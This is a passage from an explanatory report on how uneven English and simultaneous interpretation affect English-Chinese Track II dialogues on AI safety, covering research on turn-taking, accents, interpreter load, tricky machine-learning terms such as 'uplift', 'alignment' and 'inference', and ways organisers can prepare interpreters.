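Students who took more turns seemed more competent to their teammates, even after the researchers accounted for individual scores and for how well argued the teammates found each student's contributions. The effect was small. In a team of four, an extra ten percentage points of the turns moved a student up the competence ranking by about a fifth of a place.

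In general, the teams were bad at spotting their strongest members. The correlation between the rankings and the scores was 0.09 in the typical team, where 1 would be a perfect match, and it was negative in 20 of the 51 teams. Teams that recognised ability better also solved more problems.

Li and colleagues conclude that uneven English makes it harder for a team to see who knows what, and that this lowers its score. Their statistical model supports this for the teams at the table, but the evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Across all 51 teams, the simple correlation between uneven English and the team's score was about zero. The researchers also expected teams with more uneven English to divide speaking turns less equally, but they did not find this. Weak English did not lower a student's ranking once the number of turns was taken into account. So the students seem to have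 judged each other partly by how often they spoke, and we can't tell from this experiment whether hesitation made a difference.

The Chinese students also spoke less than Americans whose English their teammates rated equally good. Their share of the turns was five or six percentage points lower, when an equal share would have been 25 percent. The paper reports this gap only as a control variable, but it suggests that better English alone would not have made the discussion equal. Habits from school, unfamiliarity with American seminars, and the feeling of being a guest could all contribute. Farley and colleagues (2022) argue that research on competence in international teams has concentrated on language and neglected how safe people feel to speak up, which may depend on the standing of their home country.

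Some evidence comes from companies, where people have to work together for years. Neeley (2013), in *Language Matters*, studied a French technology company that had made English its common language. Non-native speakers felt they had lost status, however good their English was. Those who rated their English as middling were more anxious than those who rated it as poor or fluent. This may be because people with poor English don't expect to take part, while those in the middle do and then hear their own mistakes. Some of these employees asserted themselves, some held back and some studied harder, and how fluent they believed they were usually explained their behaviour better than how fluent they really were.

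*Language fluency*, an article from the French business school IÉSEG, cites earlier studies suggesting that about 40 per cent of people in multinational teams are highly fluent in English and about 20 per cent have low fluency, which leaves about 40 per cent in between. In *Bridging the Boundaries of Corporate Language Competence in Multinational Teams*, Weinzierl (2024) found through 12 interviews and a focus group that even teams of very proficient speakers report emotional strain from having to use a company language.

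Native speakers may get a corresponding benefit without earning it. Neeley and Dumas (2016), in *Unearned Status Gain*, studied 90 US-based employees of a Japanese company. When the company adopted English, the Americans' standing rose although their work had not changed. In a discussion, this benefit can make a fluent speaker's weak idea sound better than it is, as IESE, a Spanish business school, observes about multinational teams. So the meeting can overlook Lin's good objection and also accept someone else's bad one because it was expressed fluently.

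These company studies record what employees said about their experience, so they can't show how often people ignored good ideas. An employee's promotion may also depend on English, whereas the other participants in a Track II meeting have no say over Professor Lin's job.

### Does an accent make a claim less believable?

People might also doubt a claim because of the speaker's accent. Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010) tested this in *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?* with trivia such as "Ants don't sleep". American listeners heard speakers with no foreign accent, a mild one or a heavy one read the statements, and marked each statement on a 14-centimetre line from "definitely false" to "definitely true". The listeners knew that the speakers were only reading what the experimenter had written, so a speaker's knowledge should have made no difference.

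The accent made a small difference anyway. The average mark was 7.59 centimetres for native speakers, 6.95 for mild accents and 6.84 for heavy ones, so native and accented speech differed by about 5 per cent of the line. Lev-Ari and Keysar think that listeners mistake the effort of understanding for a sign that the statement is false. When they told listeners in a second experiment that the study was about this effect, the listeners rated mild accents the same as native speech but still marked heavy accents down.

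Both experiments were small, with 28 listeners after exclusions in the first, 27 in the second, and only three speakers for each type of accent. In 2021 Lev-Ari and Katarzyna Boduch-Grabka found a much larger effect with 220 British listeners and Polish accents. Listeners who had just heard British voices rated trivia at about 60 out of 100 in a British accent and 38 in a Polish one. The gap narrowed when listeners first heard several Polish speakers tell short stories.

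In *The effects of exposure and explicit stereotypes on veracity judgments*, Barlow, Beardsley and colleagues (2024) repeated the 2021 study with the same recordings and 216 listeners in England, after publishing their plan. They found no effect of accent or of which voices listeners heard first, with average ratings between 53 and 55 throughout. Listeners who agreed with more stereotypes about Polish migrants gave lower ratings to all the statements, including those read by British speakers.

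The original theory could still be right despite this result. Without practice, listeners in the 2021 study wrote down only about 36 of 60 test words correctly when they heard the Polish accents, while the 2024 listeners got about 50. If listeners doubt speakers because they are hard to understand, they shouldn't doubt speakers they understand easily. But Barlow and colleagues also list other experiments that found no effect of accent, including one in which listeners held stereotypes about foreign speakers' credibility. So an accent that is hard to understand may make a speaker seem slightly less credible, but nobody has shown this reliably, and an accent that listeners understand easily probably has no effect.

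### Is academic English anyone's first language?

The linguist Ken Hyland disputes the idea that academic publishing treats non-native speakers unfairly. In *Academic publishing and the myth of linguistic injustice* (2016), he argues that nobody grows up speaking academic English, so native speakers have to learn it too, and many struggle. He thinks experience and training matter more than a writer's first language, and that there is little good evidence of prejudice among editors. He also thinks that telling young researchers the system is against them may discourage them.

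Stephen Politzer-Ahles and several colleagues replied the same year that native speakers' difficulties do not cancel out their advantage, since a non-native speaker has to learn both academic writing and the language. In a later experiment, they gave scientists abstracts with the same content in more and less standard English. The scientists tended to rate the science higher when the English was more standard, though the researchers called their evidence preliminary. *Science over language*, a 2024 appeal to journals, also warns that reviewers often mistake imperfect English for poor science.

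The survey by Amano and colleagues partly supports both sides. The extra time spent on writing disappears with experience, as Hyland would predict. But among early-career researchers, 38 per cent of the moderate group and 36 per cent of the low group said that a journal had rejected a paper because of its English, compared with 14 per cent of native speakers. Native speakers were also far less likely to hear regularly from reviewers that their English needed work. The rejection figures rely on researchers' own accounts, and researchers may prefer to blame their English.

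This dispute matters less for meetings than it seems to, because both sides are arguing about writing. A writer can spend an extra week on a paper, ask a friend to check it or pay an editor, and the reader sees only the result. Lin has to produce his sentence while everyone watches. Hyland may well be right about journals, but Lin would still be at a disadvantage in the discussion.

### Where the second language helps

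Chinese scientists who built their careers abroad may find a technical argument easier in English than in Chinese. For them, most of the difficulties above are minor, though the French employees Neeley studied felt a loss of status even when they were fluent in English.

Thinking in a foreign language may even make people less swayed by how a choice is worded. Boaz Keysar, who also worked on the accent study, and two colleagues reported evidence for this in 2012. One of their problems described a medicine either as certain to save 200,000 of 600,000 people or as certain to let 400,000 die, which is the same outcome. In their first language, people chose this certain option much more often when they read about lives saved. In a foreign language, the difference shrank or vanished. One explanation is that a foreign language feels less emotional, so people reason more coolly. Later experiments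 found no benefit for some other errors, such as judging a decision by its result.

If the effect is real, it could help in a discussion about risk. Anna might describe a safeguard as blocking 99 per cent of dangerous requests or as letting 10,000 out of a million through, and Lin might be less swayed by which description she chose. But the people in the experiments read a short problem and had time to think. Lin may have to answer in seconds, and the effort of following Anna could easily cancel whatever he gains from being calmer.

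Native speakers can also be the hardest people in the room to follow. They tend to speak fast, swallow syllables and use idioms that textbooks don't teach. An American who says "let's table this" wants to put the subject off, while a British colleague may think he wants to discuss it now. Two people from Seoul and Beijing are less likely to use such phrases with each other. Tessa Bent and Ann Bradlow tested part of this in 2003 by playing recorded English sentences to Chinese, Korean and American listeners. The non-native listeners understood a highly proficient speaker who shared their first language as well as they understood a native speaker. So sounding native was no great help with these listeners, though the study doesn't show that native speakers are harder to understand. Anna could have taken on part of the burden by saying, "The model gave an attacker almost no extra help, even when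 it could use tools, so we think we can release it."

The last advantage belongs only to the Chinese participants. Chinese researchers routinely read English papers, but few Western researchers read Chinese. Before the meeting, Lin can read the safety report from Anna's laboratory, Anna's blog and what her critics say about her, while Anna can read only what Lin has published in English or what somebody has translated. Guest and colleagues note that slightly wrong translations of key terms in Chinese documents seem to have contributed to American misunderstandings of Chinese AI policy. At the table, Lin can also discuss Anna's proposal with a colleague in Chinese, probably without anyone on the other side understanding, which Anna cannot do in English.

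Lin knows more about Anna's position than she knows about his, which can make up for some of his difficulty. But if he can't explain his objection in English, Anna still doesn't hear it, and her laboratory goes on using the test.

### How well the findings carry over

A Track II meeting differs from the groups in most of these studies. The participants are senior and already know something about each other, and many will meet again. A chair may also decide who speaks next.

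| Finding | Evidence | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Following speech in a second language takes more effort | Laboratory tests with short sentences | Well. Expertise helps with the vocabulary, but probably less with fast or idiomatic speech |
| Reading and preparing talks take longer | Amano and colleagues | Fairly well, since the gap for talks did not shrink with seniority. But none of the scientists were Chinese, and senior people often have staff and old slides |
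| Weaker English means fewer turns in a face-to-face discussion | Li and colleagues | Partly. A chair who calls on people removes much of the race to speak, but there is no chair at dinner |
| People who speak less seem less competent | Li and colleagues | Poorly for a famous scientist, better for an official or engineer whom nobody else knows |
| People lose status when they have to use English | Neeley | Partly. Nobody's job is at stake, but senior people have more status to lose |
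| A foreign accent makes claims less believable | Lev-Ari and Keysar; not replicated by Barlow and colleagues in a related study | Poorly. Experts judge each other's claims on more than sound |
| A foreign language makes people less sensitive to wording | Written problems given to individuals | Unclear. Nobody seems to have tested it in a live negotiation |

The effect of seniority is hard to predict. Others will wait if a well-known scientist pauses for five seconds, which a student in Li and colleagues' experiment could not count on. But a well-known scientist who is used to deference at home may also be less willing to say a clumsy sentence in front of rivals. If he is one of Neeley's middling speakers, he may prefer to say nothing and let people assume that he agrees.

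Repeated meetings could help or do harm. Listeners get used to an accent quickly, sometimes in less than a minute, so by the second meeting Anna should have little trouble understanding Lin. People who come back also know the format and each other, and Guest and colleagues expect them to form stronger relationships. Lin may tell Anna privately what he could not say at the table.

But opinions of a person's ability seem harder to change. In a 2014 study of 15 teams in the German car industry, Helene Tenzer, Markus Pudelko and Anne-Wil Harzing found that people thought colleagues with a weaker command of the team's language were less technically competent, less dependable and less trustworthy. According to a summary by the University of Warwick, these opinions were very stable over time. These teams worked together far more often than Track II participants, who may meet for two days a year,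 so they had many more chances to correct a first impression.

Anna and Lin have fewer chances, but Anna can read Lin's English papers, where he had time to choose his words, and ask people who have worked with him. A car engineer might not have these sources. The participants most at risk of leaving a lasting bad impression are therefore those without English publications, such as a ministry official or an engineer from a provincial laboratory. If they say little at the first meeting, the organiser may conclude that they had little to add and invite somebody else to the second.

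## Why is machine learning vocabulary hard to interpret?

Machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples, produces new terms faster than English and Chinese speakers can agree on equivalents. An interpreter has to translate these terms while listening, remembering and talking. She can't stop to look anything up, so she may miss a hard term, or miss something easy a few seconds later because she is still working on the hard one.

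### What the interpreter does all at once

Daniel Gile, a French interpreter and researcher, wanted to explain why experienced interpreters make mistakes in speeches that contain nothing especially difficult. Gile (1999), in *Testing the Effort Models’ tightrope hypothesis in simultaneous interpreting*, divides the work into three "efforts". Listening means hearing and understanding the speaker. Memory means holding on to what the speaker has said until the interpreter has rendered it, and production means putting it into words in the other language. The interpreter also has to divide her attention among the three, which he calls coordination. He writes the load at any moment as a sum:

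total load = listening + memory + production + coordination

Gile intends this only as a rough sum, because the efforts may share some mental resources. He assumes only that each effort takes some attention and that adding another raises the total. The interpreter fails when the total exceeds the attention she has, and she can fail below that limit if she gives too much attention to one effort and too little to another.

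Gile's tightrope hypothesis is that interpreters work close to the limit of their attention most of the time. If an interpreter has 100 units of attention and a plain sentence takes 90, an acronym that takes another 15 pushes her over the limit, even if she knows what it means. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured either quantity.

Suppose Anna tells the meeting, "After RLHF, the 70-billion-parameter model refused 94 per cent of harmful requests, but a jailbreak the red team found last week cut that to 11." RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Parameters are the numbers that a model learns in training, a jailbreak is a trick for getting round its refusals, and a red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Anna needs about ten seconds to say all this. If the interpreter starts four seconds behind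 her, it goes roughly like this:

| Anna is saying | The interpreter is saying | The interpreter has to remember |
|---|---|---|
| "After RLHF, the 70-billion-parameter model refused 94 per cent…" | The end of Anna's previous sentence | RLHF, 70 billion, 94 per cent |
| "…of harmful requests, but a jailbreak the red team…" | 经过基于人类反馈的强化学习 (after reinforcement learning from human feedback) | 70 billion, which she has to convert to 700亿; 94 per cent; harmful requests; a jailbreak |
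| "…found last week cut that to 11." | 这个700亿参数的模型拒绝了94% (this 70-billion-parameter model refused 94 per cent) | Harmful requests; the jailbreak and who found it; "cut that to 11", and what "that" was |
| Her next sentence | 的有害请求，但红队上周发现的一种越狱方法把这个比例降到了11% (of harmful requests, but a jailbreak method that the red team found last week cut this share to 11 per cent) | The start of the next sentence |

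In the third row, the interpreter is speaking one number while she listens to another. If she misses the word "to", she may say 降低了11% (fell by 11 per cent) instead of 降到了11% (fell to 11 per cent). Professor Lin will then believe that the model still refuses more than 80 per cent of harmful requests.

Gile would call this a failure sequence. The interpreter concentrated on "RLHF" and "70 billion" and got both right, but lost an easy word several seconds later. Someone who checked only the technical terms in her rendering would miss the error.

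### Testing the tightrope

Gile tested his idea on ten professional interpreters in Paris, nine of whom had at least 15 years of regular experience. They interpreted 100 seconds of a press conference from English into French. The speaker, the new head of Kodak, talked in general terms about the future of photography. Gile had told the interpreters beforehand how to translate the one specialised term.

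Each of the ten interpreters made between four and nine clear errors or omissions, spread over 17 places in the speech. In eight of those places only one or two interpreters went wrong, so the words there can't have been very hard. Three interpreters turned "the imaging side of Kodak", meaning its photography business, into "Kodak's image". Seven left out "highest resolution", one of the few technical claims in the speech.

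Gile had them interpret the same recording again straight away. Most did better overall, but of the nine whose second attempts he could check, six made new mistakes in places they had got right the first time. One correctly said the first time that Kodak might distribute pictures "perhaps in a totally different way", but changed "perhaps" to "certainly" on the second attempt. In a discussion of AI risk, a mistake like that would make a scientist's guess about the future sound certain.

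One would expect these results if the interpreters were working near their limit. But ordinary lapses of attention would scatter mistakes in much the same way, and some interpreters may have shortened the second version on purpose because they had already said it all once. Nobody measured how much attention they had left. Van Paridon, Roelofs and Meyer (2019) object that it is not apparent how anyone could test the Effort Model. Gile himself seems to claim less for it than some of his readers do. In a heading in *The Effort Models*, a chapter of the third edition of his textbook, Gile (2026) calls the models "a didactic construct", meaning something for teaching. The Effort Model is a good way to think about which sentences will cause trouble, but it can't predict how many errors a given interpreter will make.

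In consecutive interpretation, the interpreter listens first and speaks afterward, but taking notes also takes up her attention, and writing a word takes longer than hearing it. In a 1991 experiment, Gile found that student interpreters who took notes lost more proper names than those who only listened. The interpreter therefore has more time to find the Chinese for "jailbreak", but she may not have a number such as 11 in her notes.

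### How far behind the speaker?

The ear-voice span gives a rough idea of how much an interpreter has to remember. The Kodak speech ran at about 150 words a minute, or two and a half words a second. An interpreter 4.1 seconds behind at that speed is holding about ten words. Du and Muñoz Martín report the 4.1-second average in *New approaches to studying the cognitive impact of a CAI tool*, citing a 2011 publication by Šárka Timarová and two colleagues on 16 professionals whose first language was Czech or Dutch.

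For English into Chinese, Du and Muñoz Martín cite average spans from Su (2020), a book mainly about interpreting aloud from a written text. Chen (2018), in *A Research on the Relationship between Tail-to-tail span and Quality*, measured spans herself with 14 fellow students and peers from three universities in Taiwan.

| Interpreters | Average span | Words held at 150 words a minute |
|---|---|---|
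| 16 professionals, first language Czech or Dutch | 4.1 seconds | About 10 |
| Professionals, English into Chinese (Su) | Between 1.2 and 3.9 seconds | 3 to 10 |
| Novices, English into Chinese (Su) | Between 0.9 and 3.3 seconds | 2 to 8 |
| 14 people, English into Chinese (Chen) | Between 1.7 and 6.4 seconds, depending on the person | 4 to 16 |

Chen's 14 participants lagged by about 3.8 seconds on average, close to the figure for the Czech and Dutch speakers. In Anna's example, the interpreter is about 16 words behind by the time she says "11", which matches the average lag of the slowest person in Chen's group.

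An interpreter who starts early has less to remember but has to guess how the sentence will end. Su's professionals waited a little longer than the novices, perhaps because they could manage the delay. According to Chen, how late the interpreter finishes matters more. She measured the time between the end of each of the speaker's sentences and the end of the Chinese version, then scored the quality of what came next. The later a participant finished a sentence, the worse the next seven seconds tended to be (a correlation of −0.61, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The seven seconds after that also tended to be worse (−0.43). Once she accounted for finishing time, the ear-voice span, or how long the interpreter waits before starting, added almost nothing to her prediction of quality.

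Part of this pattern arises because weaker interpreters both finish late and make more mistakes. But Chen also found it within the work of some individual participants. One of them fell almost 14 seconds behind while interpreting a story about schoolchildren who had banned computer games from the computer room in the mornings and then passed the computer out of the window so they could keep playing. The participant first said that the children had found a way to get round the rule, then, after a two-second pause, said that they had found a way to enforce it.

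Word order adds to the delay between English and Chinese. A long description usually follows the noun in English ("a jailbreak the red team found last week") but comes before it in Chinese ("a red-team-last-week-found jailbreak"). The interpreter can wait for the whole description, or she can start speaking and add the rest as a separate clause. *An evidence-based exploration into the effect of language-pair specificity* (Wang and Gu, 2016) examined 16 such sentences from Barack Obama's 2009 inaugural speech, which three professionals interpreted live on Chinese-language television. Each interpreter paused two or three times per sentence, often where Obama had not. Wang and Gu take this as a sign of overload, but they counted pauses only in these sentences, so we can't tell whether other sentences caused fewer. An inaugural speech is also unusually ornate.

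Machine learning adds to the interpreter's load in two ways. Its terms are often longer in Chinese, so the interpreter finishes later. RLHF is four syllables in English, but its full Chinese name, 基于人类反馈的强化学习, has eleven. Engineers also often put long descriptions after a noun, as in "a model that was fine-tuned on data its predecessor generated", and the interpreter has to reorder these phrases because Chinese puts the description before the noun.

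### Words that cause trouble

Interpreters call the parts of a speech that tend to cause errors "problem triggers". Fantinuoli (2023), writing in the magazine The Linguist, names specialised terms, numbers and proper names as the three main ones. Discussions of AI safety are full of all three, and some of the terms are harder to interpret than they seem.

Some English terms have no settled Chinese equivalent. For "uplift", in Anna's sense of extra help for an attacker, the obvious Chinese word is 提升, which means raising or improving something. An official who hears that the new model brought "no 提升" may think Anna is admitting that it is no better than the last one. "Scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools, has a literal equivalent, 脚手架, but Chinese programmers already use that word for templates that set up a new project. Fantinuoli notes that interpreters often explain a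 term instead of translating it. Here the interpreter could say 对攻击者的额外帮助 (extra help for an attacker), which is clear but has nine syllables instead of two, too many to repeat if Anna says "uplift" five times in a minute.

Acronyms and names are short, and an interpreter who misses one can't reconstruct it from the surrounding words, as they usually can with an ordinary word. In a 1984 experiment, Gile found that interpreters often failed on proper names, even one as simple as "Cliff". METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, pronounces its name "meter", so an interpreter who has never heard of it may translate it as a measuring instrument. "MoE" means mixture of experts, a way of building a model from many specialised parts, but an interpreter who usually works at education conferences would take it to mean a ministry of education. Interpreters can leave acronyms in English, as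 Chinese engineers often do. The engineers in the room will understand them, but the lawyers may not.

Large numbers are hard to interpret between English and Chinese because English groups them by thousands, while Chinese groups them by ten thousands (万) and hundred millions (亿). Seventy billion becomes seven hundred 亿, and 1.2 million becomes 120万, so the interpreter has to convert the digits as well as translate the words. A gigawatt, a common measure for large data centres, can be 吉瓦 in Chinese, but newspapers often write 百万千瓦, a million kilowatts. "FLOPs" may mean the number of calculations that went into training a model, while "FLOPS" means the number that a computer does each second, and the two sound the same. A tenfold error can matter a great deal, because the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, while California's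 law on frontier AI starts at 10^26.

Ordinary words with a technical meaning can be more dangerous than unfamiliar ones, because the interpreter may not notice that she needs to think about them. A model's "weights" (权重) are the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. If an interpreter uses 重量, which means physical weight, listeners will probably work out the mistake because the sentence makes no sense. A mistake is worse when the sentence still makes sense. In AI research, "alignment" (对齐) means making a system pursue the goals that people intend, but diplomats also use the English word for countries or policies that are in step. When an American says, "We need more alignment work between our labs and yours", he may want joint research on the behaviour of AI systems, or he may want the laboratories to adopt similar policies. The interpreter has to choose, unless she uses 对齐, which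 can sometimes convey both meanings because Chinese office workers also use it for getting colleagues to agree.

Another example is "safety case", which means a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. An interpreter who knows only the usual meaning of "case" may say 安全案例, which sounds like an account of something that turned out safely. 安全论证 (safety argument) is closer. A Chinese official who thinks a laboratory has promised examples will accept much less than one who expects an argument.

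Finally, two English terms may have the same Chinese equivalent, so even a correct interpretation into Chinese loses the distinction between them. An interpreter working into English has to choose one of the two terms, although the Chinese speaker may never have had the distinction in mind.

| English terms | Common Chinese term | What the Chinese term leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | 安全 | Whether the danger is an accident or an attacker |
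| Inference and reasoning | 推理 | Whether a model is simply running or is working through a problem step by step |
| Interpretability and explainability | 可解释性 | Whether researchers understand what happens inside the model or users get reasons for its answers |

The Chinese terms for inference and reasoning overlap only partly. Engineers in Taiwan usually say 推論 for inference and keep 推理 for reasoning, and mainland statisticians use 推断 for drawing conclusions from data. Many English speakers also use "interpretability" and "explainability" loosely, so an interpreter who mixes them up may be no less precise than the speaker. But if a Chinese laboratory promises to improve 可解释性, the interpreter's choice between the two English words will make the promise sound like either a research programme or a service to customers.

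In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to signal more attention to crime and national security. This change can be lost in Chinese because the most direct translation of both names is 人工智能安全研究所. An interpreter could use 安保 for "security", but this word makes people think of security guards.

The problem also occurs in the opposite direction. English has one word, "verification", where Chinese usually separates 核查, checking that a country has kept its promises, as arms inspectors do, from 验证, testing whether something works, as engineers do. If Anna says that an agreement on AI "needs verification", an interpreter who chooses 核查 makes her sound as if she wants inspectors in Lin's laboratory. She may want this, but the interpreter should not have to decide for her.

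### One sentence into Chinese and back

Suppose Anna says, "We want labs to report the inference compute of their reasoning models." Inference is the use of a trained model to produce answers, and inference compute is the computing power this takes. A reasoning model has learned to work through a problem, sometimes at great length, before it answers. The proposal makes sense because these models can get better results by using more computing power after training, so a rule that covers only training may miss part of what they can do.

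The interpreter says 我们希望各实验室报告其推理模型的推理算力. This is good Chinese and an accurate translation. Word for word, it means "We hope each laboratory reports the 推理 computing power of its 推理 models".

Professor Lin understands this because he knows that 推理算力 normally contrasts with 训练算力, the computing power for training, and that 推理模型 now usually means a reasoning model. The ministry official beside him may not know these usages. He could take 推理模型 to mean any model in use, or 推理算力 to mean a kind of thinking power. The official agrees anyway and repeats the phrase in Chinese: "We can report the 推理算力 of our 推理模型."

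Now an interpreter has to put his answer into English. If she also interpreted Anna, she can reuse Anna's words. But if a colleague has just taken over, or if the official brings up the rule again after lunch, Anna could hear any of the following.

| What Anna hears | What the laboratory would report |
|---|---|
| "the inference compute of our reasoning models" | The computing power its reasoning models use when they answer people |
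| "the inference compute of our inference models" | The computing power that all its models use, including simple chatbots |
| "the reasoning power of our reasoning models" | How well the models solve problems, for example their test scores |

The last version is wrong, but an interpreter without a technical background could easily produce it, because 算力 ends in the character for power or strength, and "reasoning power" is a natural English phrase. Anna might be pleasantly surprised. She asked for figures on computing power and thinks the Chinese side has offered test results instead. If nobody asks about it, both sides will go home thinking they agreed on something.

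Anna needs to ask the official about something that happens: "When a customer asks your model a question, would you report how much computing power it uses to answer?" In Chinese, this can be asked without the word 推理: 客户向你们的模型提问时，你们会报告它回答问题用了多少算力吗？ The official can say yes, or he can say that he had been thinking of test scores. Asking him to repeat himself would not help, since he would use the same words and the interpreter would probably give the same answer. Asking "Do you mean inference or reasoning?" would not help either, because the interpreter might have to translate both words as 推理.

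A second question settles which models he means: "Would you report this only for models that work through a problem before they answer, or for every model you offer?" The participants could then agree to say 运行算力, "running compute", for the rest of the day. Everyone in the room will know what it means, though it isn't the standard term in either language.

The interpreter may notice the ambiguity before anyone else. If she is interpreting consecutively at the table, she can ask the speaker what he meant, as good interpreters do. This is much harder from a booth because the speaker is already on the next sentence, so the chair has to watch for answers that don't quite fit the question. Anna is also in a good position to notice if she knows the subject well enough to wonder why someone is offering her test scores.

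### How often do interpreters get it wrong?

The best evidence on interpreting technical terms between English and Chinese comes from a study of students. In *Terminology Preparation for Simultaneous Interpreters*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds, Xu (2015) tested master's students in interpreting whose first language was Chinese. They interpreted speeches about seabed mining and fast reactors, a type of nuclear reactor. Xu gave them documents on each subject several days in advance and compared different ways of preparing. The table shows results for the groups that prepared without special software.

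| Speech | Terms in the speech | Left out | Replaced by a wrong term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed mining, English into Chinese | 169 | 27% | 16% |
| Fast reactors, English into Chinese | 86 | 29% | 14% |
| Seabed mining, Chinese into English | 138 | 39% | 19% |
| Fast reactors, Chinese into English | 145 | 33% | 16% |

These students lost or replaced about 43 per cent of the terms when they interpreted into Chinese, and between 49 and 58 per cent when they interpreted into English, their second language. A smaller share of terms had other faults, such as a distorted meaning or bad grammar.

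Omissions were about twice as common as wrong terms, and they are harder for the audience to notice. Anna may ask about a strange word, but if the interpreter drops "after fine-tuning" from a sentence about test scores, the sentence still sounds complete and she has no reason to think anything is missing.

Xu also found that students who got more terms right received higher marks for their interpretation overall, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.97 in these groups. These correlations probably overstate the importance of terms, because better students tend to do better on both measures and Xu was the first marker for both, although two colleagues checked samples of her marking.

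The students were also still some way below professional standard, averaging about 55 per cent in a simultaneous interpretation exam where more than 70 would have meant a solid professional performance. Professionals should therefore lose fewer terms, but good figures for them are hard to find. In Gile's Kodak experiment, even experienced interpreters made several clear mistakes in less than two minutes of general speech. We can't calculate an error rate from these results, because Gile listed the mistakes but did not count the rest of the speech.

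Interpreting students have similar trouble with numbers. In 2018 Bart Desmet, Mieke Vandierendonck and Bart Defrancq reported that students interpreting speeches full of numbers got about 57 per cent of the numbers right without technical help. Only two of the ten professionals in Gile's experiment missed the figures in the Kodak speech, but these were just "ninety percent" and "ten percent", which are easy to remember because they add up to a hundred, and the speaker said what they referred to in the same sentence. A table of test results read aloud at normal speed would be much harder to interpret.

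Error rates also depend on what researchers count as an error. Du and Muñoz Martín had 22 Chinese trainees interpret an English talk about health and found that, in the first round, only about a fifth of the target terms matched the agreed glossary exactly. The rest weren't necessarily wrong, since an interpreter can use a different term that is just as good. The same problem would arise in an AI safety discussion, since two Chinese professors may well disagree about the best word for "scaffolding".

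No error rate for interpretation at AI safety meetings seems to be public. Measuring one would require recording both the speakers and the interpreters, and few participants in a private meeting would agree to that. Xu's experiment is probably the closest substitute, as it used the same two languages and speeches with many technical terms. Her students had an easier task in one respect, because nuclear engineers have had decades to settle on Chinese names for the parts of a reactor. In other ways a safety dialogue is easier, because many of the Chinese scientists know the English terms and can correct an interpreter's mistakes themselves, and people repeat themselves more in a discussion than when reading out a speech.

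Lin is therefore likely to recover what the interpreter loses when Anna speaks. Anna can't do the same when Lin speaks Chinese, because she has only the English in her headset. Xu's students also lost more terms when interpreting from Chinese into English.

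## Which preparations make interpretation more accurate?

Most useful preparation consists of giving interpreters the terms they will need early. An interpreter who first hears "uplift" during a talk has no time to work out what it means, but she could have done so the week before. Researchers have tested some ways of sharing terms in advance, mostly on students. Other remedies, such as having a bilingual researcher correct mistakes in the room, are based on common sense and organisers' habits.

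### Papers and slides in advance

If a speaker sends slides a week early, the interpreter has time to ask about a term like "uplift", whose intended sense is not in any dictionary, and to prepare a Chinese phrase for it. The term then takes less attention from the interpreter, who is less likely to miss the easy word that follows.

In *The role of advance preparation in simultaneous interpreting* (2015), Stephanie Díaz-Galaz, Presentación Padilla and María Teresa Bajo had students and professionals interpret specialised speeches with and without preparation. Both groups were more accurate and stayed closer behind the speaker when they had prepared. In an older experiment, Linda Anderson gave twelve professionals the full text of a speech beforehand, a summary or nothing, and found no reliable difference between the three conditions. With so few people, she could easily have missed a modest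 benefit.

Some of Xu's students at Leeds prepared with software that picked out likely terms from a collection of texts on the subject (a corpus) and showed each term in real sentences. These students got about 7.5 per cent more terms right than those who prepared by hand, and left out about 9 per cent fewer. Even if the first figure is read generously as percentage points, a group that had been losing 43 per cent of terms would still lose about 35 per cent.

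Sending papers to interpreters in advance costs almost nothing, but speakers often finish their slides on the plane, and a laboratory may not want an interpreter to carry its unpublished results to another country. A manuscript can also mislead. If a speaker reran a test last night and says "14 per cent" where the text has 11, an interpreter who is reading along may say 11. Slides also cover only the presentation, while most people come to a Track II meeting for the discussion. An organiser can avoid some of these problems by asking each participant for two published papers, which contain the words that person tends to use.

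### An hour with a scientist

An interpreter can't learn from papers how a term sounds. She may have read "METR" twenty times and still not recognise it when an American says "meter". On a video call, a scientist can say the names and acronyms aloud, give the units that go with each number, and explain which pairs of words she must not confuse. The interpreter can ask what a listener would wrongly conclude if she used one word in place of the other, which papers rarely explain.

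A briefing call takes an hour of a scientist's time and a paid hour for each interpreter. A scientist who gives the briefing alone teaches one side's usage. For example, if Anna explains "safety case" alone, the interpreter will learn what it means at Anna's laboratory. It would be better for Anna and Professor Lin to give the briefing together, so that they find out before the meeting if they disagree about a term. There seem to be no published measurements of how much such briefings help.

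### Interpreters who know the subject

Guest and colleagues recommend using an interpreter who knows machine learning, but few people with that knowledge can also interpret simultaneously, and fewer still will have the trust of both sides.

An organiser who can't find such a person can develop one by hiring the same interpreters for every round. The dialogue on AI and national security between Brookings and Tsinghua has kept consistent teams of experts through two American administrations, according to Brookings (2025). The same policy would suit interpreters. By the third meeting, they would know how particular speakers build an argument and which ones swallow the ends of their sentences.

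A bilingual doctoral student who replaces a professional interpreter will know the terms, but can probably manage only short passages in the consecutive mode, because listening and speaking at once is a trained skill. The student is also more likely to mistakenly correct what the speaker says. If Lin makes an unusual claim about fine-tuning, a student who knows the standard view may give Anna that instead. A professional who knows the subject can make the same mistake, which is hard to catch because the result sounds sensible.

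### Someone who corrects mistakes in the room

A bilingual researcher can sit at the table solely to check the interpretation, listening to both the speaker and the interpreter. If the speaker says that refusals fell to 11 per cent and the interpreter says that they fell by 11 per cent, the researcher signals to the chair, who repeats the figure. If she only has a better word for "scaffolding", she sends the booth a message without interrupting the talks.

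The organiser has to decide beforehand which interpreting errors justify an interruption. Errors in numbers, negations, conditions such as "unless", and any word that will go into a recommendation probably do. Correcting every other error would tire the interpreter and the participants.

In official talks, each delegation's interpreter can already check the other's work by listening to it. At a Track II meeting, the person checking the interpretation usually comes from one of the two sides, and when she corrects the rendering of a speaker from the other side, she can seem to be arguing with him. One checker from each side would avoid this, but it takes two knowledgeable people out of the discussion. Checkers will also miss errors, since following two languages at once is tiring and omissions are easy to overlook. A chair can catch some of these errors by reading back the figures and promises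 in both languages at the end of each session. Whether any AI safety dialogue does this is not public.

### Prompts on a screen

Computer-assisted interpreting (CAI) tools show interpreters terms, numbers or names while they work. Older tools are searchable word lists, while newer ones use speech recognition to detect these items and display them automatically.

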